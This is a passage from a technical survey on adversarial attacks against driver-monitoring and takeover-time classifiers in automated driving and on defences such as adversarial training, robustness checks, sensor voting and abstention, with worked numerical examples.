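Researchers have studied attacks on gaze estimation since at least 2021, when *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* appeared. Feng's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation* (2023), used PGD and examined the effect of the noise limit, the step size and the number of steps. These settings matter because a badly tuned PGD attack can make a model look robust, as the eye-closure study shows.

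An attack that changes a gaze network's output for one image would hardly affect a takeover classifier that averages gaze over ten seconds. At 60 readings a second, a single reading would have to be wrong by about 16 scaled units to move the average by 0.0265, the takeover-time network's mean minimum perturbation. To move it that far with small errors, an attacker would have to shift the gaze estimates in the same direction for most of the window. Counts and sequences of fixations are more vulnerable, because one false jump in gaze can split a fixation in two.

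### From stored data to a working sensor

For all the driver-state results with figures above, the researchers altered stored images, recordings or features, where they could set each value exactly. A change in the cabin would first have to pass through the sensor and the processing software.

Timing is another obstacle. Wu points out in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* that earlier EEG attacks, including the one on drowsiness estimates, needed the complete recording to calculate the change. By then, the signal would already have reached the classifier. An attack on a takeover classifier with a ten-second window would have the same problem.

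Wu and colleagues later avoided this by calculating a fixed pattern in advance and adding it as soon as the signal began. They tested the patterns on systems that let people spell words using brain signals. For two people, an attacker could choose the letter more than 90% of the time on average. The patterns could work live in principle, but these tests also used public recordings, and the researchers added the patterns after the electrodes had measured the signal.

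Studies of road-facing cameras provide better evidence that a physical change can cause errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which printed patterns, filmed by real cameras, caused wrong classifications or steering errors from different angles and in different light. A driver-monitoring camera could be similarly vulnerable, but those results don't show how often an attack on one would succeed.

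The same review describes attacks by Wang and colleagues that made an object detector fail more than 70% of the time, yet did not affect the complete driving system. The rest of the software tracks objects over time and plans the car's path, and it can compensate for errors in single images. A takeover controller that averages its inputs and keeps a fixed minimum time budget might also withstand an attack that changes the classifier's prediction.

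### Attacking a takeover classifier

In the most closely related study, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues examined drivers rather than classifiers. They used a Level 3 driving simulator to study how people take over when an attack disrupts the automation. Their preliminary results suggest that whether explanations help drivers depends on the type of attack.

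Newer models such as *Driver-Net* (2025) would be suitable targets. It combines images from three cameras to classify a driver's readiness and reaches an accuracy of up to 95.8% on data from the University of Leeds driving simulator. Testing is needed to find out whether using three views makes an attack harder, because several views must be altered to change the prediction, or easier, because altering any one of them is enough.

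A useful attack on the takeover-time network would start with drivers who are actually slow to take over and try to produce a "fast" prediction. It would limit the changes in each feature to errors its sensor can make, and keep related features, such as the distances to the two lane edges, consistent with each other. Applying the changes to the raw signals, before smoothing and feature extraction, would show whether the processing removes them.

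Engineers could also use the network to check the attacks. Grese and colleagues have already used a solver to find the smallest perturbations that change the prediction from slow to fast for 500 inputs. If PGD needed perturbations twice as large on those inputs, it would be overestimating robustness for at least this network, and engineers could improve its settings before using it on a camera model too large for a solver.

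## Reducing the effect of unstable predictions

Engineers can retrain a takeover classifier so that small input changes are less likely to alter its predictions, but this may make it less accurate on ordinary data. They can also leave the classifier as it is and have the controller act more cautiously when a prediction looks unstable, which usually means more alerts.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the recorded inputs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each input:

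minimise the average of max L(x′, y), where x′ can be any input in B(x, ε)

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for most networks, so engineers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. They repeat the attack throughout training because the perturbation that increases the loss most changes as the weights change.

The earlier linear classifier, s = 0.8g + 0.6v − 1, gives one slow driver a score of 0.04. If both readings can be 0.05 too low, the score can fall to −0.03, which changes the prediction to "fast". Changing the constant from −1 to −0.92 would prevent this by raising the driver's score to 0.12 and the minimum perturbation from 0.029 to 0.086. But every other driver's score also rises by 0.08, so a fast driver who used to score −0.05 now scores 0.03 and is wrongly classified as "slow".

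More training can't always remove this conflict. If a slow driver and a fast driver differ by less than 2ε on every feature, their boxes overlap, and no classifier can label every point in both correctly. The takeover-time network's data probably contain many such pairs near the category limits.

One way to reduce the effect of altered inputs is to train the model against only the dangerous error, which is predicting that a drowsy driver is awake. In their heart-rate study, Vitorino and colleagues added one slightly altered copy of each drowsy example to the training data and left the awake examples unchanged. They then repeated the attack that had tried to turn "drowsy" predictions into "awake" ones. The table gives F1 scores for two of their six models. The nearest-neighbour model classifies each input by a vote of the most similar training examples.

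| Model | Ordinary training: unaltered data | Ordinary training: after attack | Adversarial training: unaltered data | Adversarial training: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 150-second windows | 77% | 60% or less | 79% | 79% |
| Nearest neighbours, 180-second windows | 77% | 60% or less | 83% | 73% |

Neither model lost accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the attack did not lower the retrained XGBoost model's score. This is the best result described here for defending a driver-state classifier, but there is reason to doubt that it would hold elsewhere. The same software produced both the altered training copies and the attack, so the models may have learned to resist only that software's changes.

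The extra copies also doubled the number of drowsy examples, which were in the minority. That alone could make a model predict "drowsy" more readily and improve its score on unaltered data. Training another set of models on exact duplicates would separate this effect from that of the alterations.

The test set was probably also small. Reaction-time tests like those used in these recordings usually last ten minutes. If the heart recordings were that long too, 14 people with three sessions each would provide about 210 windows of 180 seconds, 63 of them for testing. The rise from 77% to 83% could then depend on about four windows.

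Alparslan and Kim had much less success with their eye-closure networks. They attacked all the training images, added the altered images to the training data and retrained the networks, using a separate network for each attack. Then they attacked the retrained networks. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after retraining.

| Model | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 82% → 82% | 52% → 54% | 56% → 55% |
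| Eyes, with rotated, shifted and zoomed copies | 87% → 85% | 51% → 51% | 69% → 50% |
| Faces | 79% → 81% | 49% → 49% | 62% → 53% |
| Faces, with rotated, shifted and zoomed copies | 84% → 83% | 51% → 51% | 60% → 50% |

Accuracy never rose by more than 2.3 percentage points, and fell by 19 in the worst case. Three of the four retrained FGSM networks seem to have given every attacked image the same label. The two face networks correctly classified 239 (49.28%) and 246 (50.72%) of the 485 test images. Those counts add up to 485, as they would if one network labeled every image "open" and the other labeled every image "closed". The published precision and F1 scores also fit this explanation.

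The defence probably failed because the added images came from attacks on the original network. Retraining changes the weights, so the old attacks are no longer the most harmful. If Alparslan and Kim ran each attack on the training images only once, the network never learned to resist attacks on its new weights. The oddities in their results for the undefended network also make it hard to tell whether the defence was weak or the experiment was faulty.

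They do not report the retrained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so the effect of retraining on ordinary accuracy is unknown. They do report it for training with rotated, shifted and zoomed copies, a milder change to the training data. For the eye network, adding the copies lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 points and raised accuracy under attack by an average of 6. For the face network, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points and raised accuracy under attack by an average of only 1.3.

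### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers can use a solver instead of an attack to find the altered inputs. They give each counterexample it finds the same label as the original input, add it to the training data, retrain the network and run the solver again.

The network solved by hand earlier, D = h₁ − 2h₂, predicts "slow" for the driver with g = 1 (looking away) and v = 0.4 (speed). At δ = 0.16, a solver can return the counterexample g = 0.84 and v = 0.56, where D is −0.04 and the prediction is "fast". If retraining with this point labelled "slow" changes the formula to D = h₁ − h₂, D rises to 0.18 at the counterexample, and the driver's minimum perturbation rises from 0.15 to 0.2.

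The next counterexample is at a different corner of the box, near g = 0.8 and v = 0.2, where both readings are lower. The new formula also affects other drivers. For someone with g = 0.8 and v = 1, D rises from −0.6 to 0.1, so the prediction changes from "fast" to "slow". If that driver really is fast, the network has become less accurate.

Retraining also changes the network's weights, so proofs about the old network don't apply to the new one. Repeating Grese and colleagues' searches after each retraining would have been slow in 2021, but is much more practical with current verifiers.

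Giving a counterexample the original input's label makes sense when the two inputs differ by no more than a plausible sensor error. A counterexample half a standard deviation away may represent a driver who actually responds faster, in which case training the network to predict "slow" would introduce an error. Counterexamples that no driver or faulty sensor could produce do less harm, but they use up some of a small network's capacity on inputs it will never receive.

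### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. The usual formula turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them less equal. Engineers choose the T that gives the true categories the highest probabilities on data they kept out of training, usually by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the true category.

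Suppose a network gives one driver scores of 4 for fast, 2 for medium and 0.5 for slow.

| Category | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 85.8% | 64.9% |
| Medium | 2 | 11.6% | 23.9% |
| Slow | 0.5 | 2.6% | 11.3% |

The network predicts "fast" at either temperature because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest. This is true of every input, so changing the temperature doesn't invalidate any counterexample or proof of stability, and the minimum perturbation stays the same.

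Temperature scaling can still change what the car does. Under the earlier cost matrix, the controller should prepare for a slow takeover when the probability of one is above about 4.8%. For this driver, it would do nothing at T = 1 but sound an alert at T = 2. The size of the input error that cancels the alert may also change, since the alert depends on a probability, not the predicted category.

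The data used to choose T have to be independent of the training data. If they contain copies of training records, as the takeover-time network's test set probably did, the network will predict those copies correctly, its high confidence will look justified, and the chosen T will be too low. An attacker can also search for input changes that produce a wrong prediction with high confidence, and a single T chosen on ordinary data does nothing to prevent this.

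### Lowering the assumed attention level

Calinescu and colleagues planned for the 2021 Safe-SCAD controller to lower the driver's assumed attention level, for example from attentive to semi-attentive, whenever the sensor data were outside the regions that the solver had verified as robust. If DeepTake predicts that the driver won't take over at all, the controller treats the driver as inattentive even when the sensor data are inside a robust region.

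The researchers were still developing this part when they published the design. The existing proofs are for the takeover-time network. Engineers would have to redo them for DeepTake, using boxes instead of the overly large balls, before the controller could rely on them.

A more basic problem is that an alert can't make an unstable prediction stable. While the assumed level is below attentive, a timer regularly reactivates the controller so that it can try other alerts or slow the car. This is sensible if the driver is looking at a phone. But if the driver is watching the road and just has unusually large pupils, no alert will move the readings into a verified region, and the warnings could continue for the rest of the journey. The controller would need to record why the level is low and respond differently when the reason is doubt about the prediction.

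To choose the alerts and speeds, Calinescu and colleagues describe the drive as a continuous-time Markov chain. This is a model in which a system moves between states at fixed average rates, and the next move depends only on the current state. If attentive drivers lost attention at a rate of r per minute, the chance of doing so within t minutes would be

1 − e^(−rt)

With an invented rate of 0.1 per minute, that is 39% within five minutes.

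The researchers score each possible controller on risk, nuisance to the driver and progress on the journey. They look for controllers that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other controller does better on one measure without doing worse on another. A designer then decides, for instance, how much extra nuisance is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

With three attention levels, two alerts and two speeds, a controller chooses among eight combinations of alerts and speed in each of 16 situations where the driver isn't fully attentive, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. Calinescu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates so far, to approximate the Pareto-optimal set for a four-hour drive. This took 99 seconds on a desktop computer.

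The calculations for each controller are exact only within the model. The rates at which drivers lose and regain attention have to come from experiments, and the researchers found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. These rates depend on which alerts are currently on, but not on how many earlier alerts the driver has ignored, so the model leaves out the possibility that repeated alerts become less effective. It also assumes that the driver's attention level is always predicted correctly.

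### Putting prediction errors into the model

DeepDECS, a later method from the same group, accounts for the missing errors. According to the University of York's *combined verification*, DeepDECS verifies the neural network both during development and while the car is driving. The controller can then rely on trustworthy predictions and act conservatively on the others.

During development, engineers check whether the network's confidence on each test input is above a threshold and whether the prediction is locally robust for a chosen δ. They group the inputs by the results of both checks and build a confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted categories, for each group.

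The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 test inputs for a two-category takeover classifier and, for simplicity, combine all inputs that failed either check.

| | Passed both checks: predicted slow | Passed both checks: predicted fast | Failed a check: predicted slow | Failed a check: predicted fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is slow | 97 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| Driver is fast | 10 | 490 | 60 | 240 |

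Of the 763 "fast" predictions, 33 (4.3%) are wrong. This error rate is just below the 4.8% threshold, so without the checks the controller would accept all 763. The checks separate them into 493 trusted predictions, of which 3 (0.6%) are wrong, and 270 others, of which 30 (11.1%) are wrong. The controller should therefore accept the trusted predictions and alert the driver for the others.

With the earlier penalties of 100 for missing a slow driver and 5 for a needless alert, accepting every "fast" prediction gives a total penalty of 33 × 100 + 70 × 5 = 3,650. Alerting the driver whenever a check fails reduces the total by about half, to 3 × 100 + 310 × 5 = 1,850. But it also raises the number of alerts from 237 to 507, and most of the additional alerts go to fast drivers.

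The same counts go into the Markov model. When a driver becomes slow, the model no longer moves to a single state in which the controller knows this. It moves to one of four states, according to the prediction and the checks:

- a trusted "slow", with a probability of 48.5%
- a trusted "fast", 1.5%
- an untrusted "slow", 35%
- an untrusted "fast", 15%

The search for the best controller then determines an action for each case. If the controller skips the alert only when a "fast" prediction is trusted, it fails to alert 1.5% of slow drivers at first.

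How long a driver stays missed depends on whether the errors persist. If every prediction were independent, the chance of missing the same driver twice in a row would be 0.02%. If the cause is a constant offset in the eye tracker, the second prediction will probably be wrong too, and the chance of two misses stays close to the 1.5% chance of one. A confusion matrix doesn't show the order of the errors, so engineers would have to measure their persistence separately.

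The robustness check also has to be fast enough to run in the car. It needs only one solver query for a fixed δ, rather than a full binary search. If each search in the 2021 experiment took 17 queries, a query took about 17 seconds on average, which is too slow. Current tools might be fast enough. The car could also treat a query that runs out of time as a failed check, which would be safe but would add even more alerts.

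### What the robustness check adds against an attacker

The check increases how much an attacker must change an input. Suppose a slow driver's input needs a perturbation of at least m before the network predicts "fast". For an altered input to be classified as "fast" and pass the check for δ, the network must predict "fast" everywhere within δ of it. The network never predicts "fast" within m of the original input, so the boxes around the two inputs can't overlap. The attacker therefore has to change at least one feature by at least m + δ.

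For the least stable of the 500 slow inputs that Grese and colleagues tested, the smallest change that could alter the prediction was 0.0013 scaled units. With a check at δ = 0.05, fooling the controller would require a deliberate or accidental change of at least 0.0513, about 40 times as much.

However, many ordinary predictions would fail the check. The mean smallest perturbation that changed a prediction to any other category was 0.0265, so at most 53% of inputs can have needed a perturbation of 0.05 or more. At least 47% would therefore fail, even with perfect sensors. Checking only whether a "fast" prediction could become "slow" would reject fewer inputs and protect equally well against mistaking a slow driver for a fast one.

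The check gives no protection beyond this distance. An attacker who can enter any feature values can copy those of an attentive driver whose prediction is very stable, and the controller will accept them. The error rates in the confusion matrix don't apply here, because they are averages over ordinary test inputs and an attacker can choose one of the rare inputs that the network gets wrong.

### When the error rates no longer apply

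DeepDECS also assumes that the test data resemble the conditions in which the car will drive. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) examined what happens when mobile robots operate in conditions that differ from the test data. A neural network predicts whether another robot is about to cause a collision, and the controller makes its robot move or wait accordingly.

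In a worked example, the network missed 10 of 210 collisions (5%) in the first set of test data, and the Markov model gave the controller a 93.5% chance of finishing a movement without a collision. After the inputs changed, the network missed 1,200 of 1,300 collisions (92%). The same controller's modelled chance of finishing without a collision fell to 78.8%, below the required 90%, though the original calculation would still have given 93.5%.

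In one simulation, a robot with the unrepaired network was safe 78.6% of the time. A robot with a network that guessed at random was safe 81.2% of the time, although only half of the guesses were right, compared with 69% of the unrepaired network's predictions. The robot with the guessing network also took longer over each movement, probably because it waited more often.

Fan and Lin reduced the effect of unstable predictions by monitoring the network's recent predictions and retraining it on its mistakes when accuracy fell below 90%. They then measured the network's error rates again and chose a new controller, while a second copy of the system kept running. Accuracy rose to 86% and safety to 90.5%, with almost no loss of speed.

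The shift in this experiment was extreme because the original training data came from a small neighbourhood around a single point. A takeover model trained on 17 young adults would probably not fail as badly with older drivers, but its error rates could easily double or triple. If the share of trusted slow drivers whom the network classifies as fast rose from 3% to 20% in the invented example, the penalty would rise from 1,850 to 3,550, but the engineers' model would still predict 1,850.

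Monitoring would also be harder in a car than in a robot. Whether a robot has collided is soon known, but a driver's takeover time can be measured only when a takeover happens, which on a motorway may be once per journey. A carmaker could collect results from many cars, but would have few for any one driver. Drivers who ignore a request, or whose car stops before they respond, provide no takeover time, and leaving them out would make the error rates look too low.

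Calinescu and colleagues rely on the minimum-risk manoeuvre to keep the car safe when a prediction is wrong. The manoeuvre limits the harm from a single error, but it doesn't reduce the needless alerts or stops that frequent distrust of predictions can cause. It also doesn't help in Level 2 cars, which the researchers hoped to adapt their approach to later.

### Agreement between sensors

A controller can also compare predictions from classifiers that use separate sensors. For example, one might use only eye tracking, a second only heart and skin signals, and a third only vehicle data. Suppose each misclassifies 5% of slow drivers as fast and 10% of fast drivers as slow, and their errors are independent.

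| Rule for accepting "fast" | Slow drivers called fast | Fast drivers called slow |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier predicts it | 5% | 10% |
| At least two of three predict it | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three predict it | 0.01% | 27% |

A majority vote among three predictions reduces both errors. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates the dangerous error, but more than a quarter of fast drivers get a needless alert. An attacker would have to change all three predictions to defeat the stricter rule and two to defeat the majority vote.

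These figures depend heavily on the three classifiers making errors independently. If a single cause, such as a software fault or an unfamiliar kind of driver, made all three misjudge the same 1% of slow drivers, both rules would miss at least that 1%. For the strictest rule, that is about 80 times the figure in the table.

Using several networks on the same camera provides much less protection. In Florez-Zela's 2026 tests on eye images, mild noise caused three of the six networks to classify most or all open eyes as closed, so a vote among the six would often have ended in a tie.

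Splitting the inputs also gives each classifier less information. A takeover classifier that used only heart data from a ten-second window, much shorter than the windows in the drowsiness study, might be wrong so often that its vote would make the combined prediction worse.

### Averaging and abstention

Averaging predictions over time removes brief errors. If a classifier makes one prediction a second and the controller follows the majority of the last five, a single wrong prediction has no effect. A real change in the driver's readiness takes three seconds to alter the majority, and a car at 130 km/h travels 108 metres in that time.

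Consecutive predictions are not independent when their input windows overlap. Two ten-second windows that start a second apart share nine seconds of data, so an error in the first prediction is likely to appear in the second as well. Averaging five such predictions therefore helps much less than averaging five independent ones.

The delay is much longer for signals that need long windows. In the heart-rate study, consecutive windows overlapped by half, so the 150-second model produced a new prediction every 75 seconds. If a driver suddenly became drowsy and the model needed half a window of drowsy data to detect it, detection would take 75 to 150 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 2.7 to 5.4 kilometres in that time. Vitorino and colleagues did not test windows longer than 210 seconds because they considered them too slow for near real-time use.

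The controller could avoid some of the delay by responding to the first "slow" prediction at once but requiring five "fast" predictions in a row before switching the alert off. A brief error would then rarely switch off the alert for a slow driver. But if the classifier misclassified a fast driver as slow 10% of the time, and the errors were independent, the alert would be on for 41% of the drive. A silent measure, such as sending a planned takeover request earlier, would therefore suit this rule better than a chime.

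Abstention means the classifier gives no category when its prediction is too uncertain. The controller then uses a rule that doesn't need a prediction, such as a fixed minimum time budget. Euro NCAP already allows driver monitors to do something similar when the driver wears very dark glasses.

Abstaining can make a classifier look better than it is. In the invented DeepDECS example, the classifier labels 89.7% of all 1,000 inputs correctly. If it abstains whenever a check fails, its accuracy on the remaining 600 rises to 97.8%. But it gives no answer for 100 of the 200 slow drivers, compared with 300 of the 800 fast ones. Whether those 100 drivers get enough time depends entirely on the fallback rule. Engineers should report how often the classifier abstains for slow drivers, and test the fallback on those drivers in particular.
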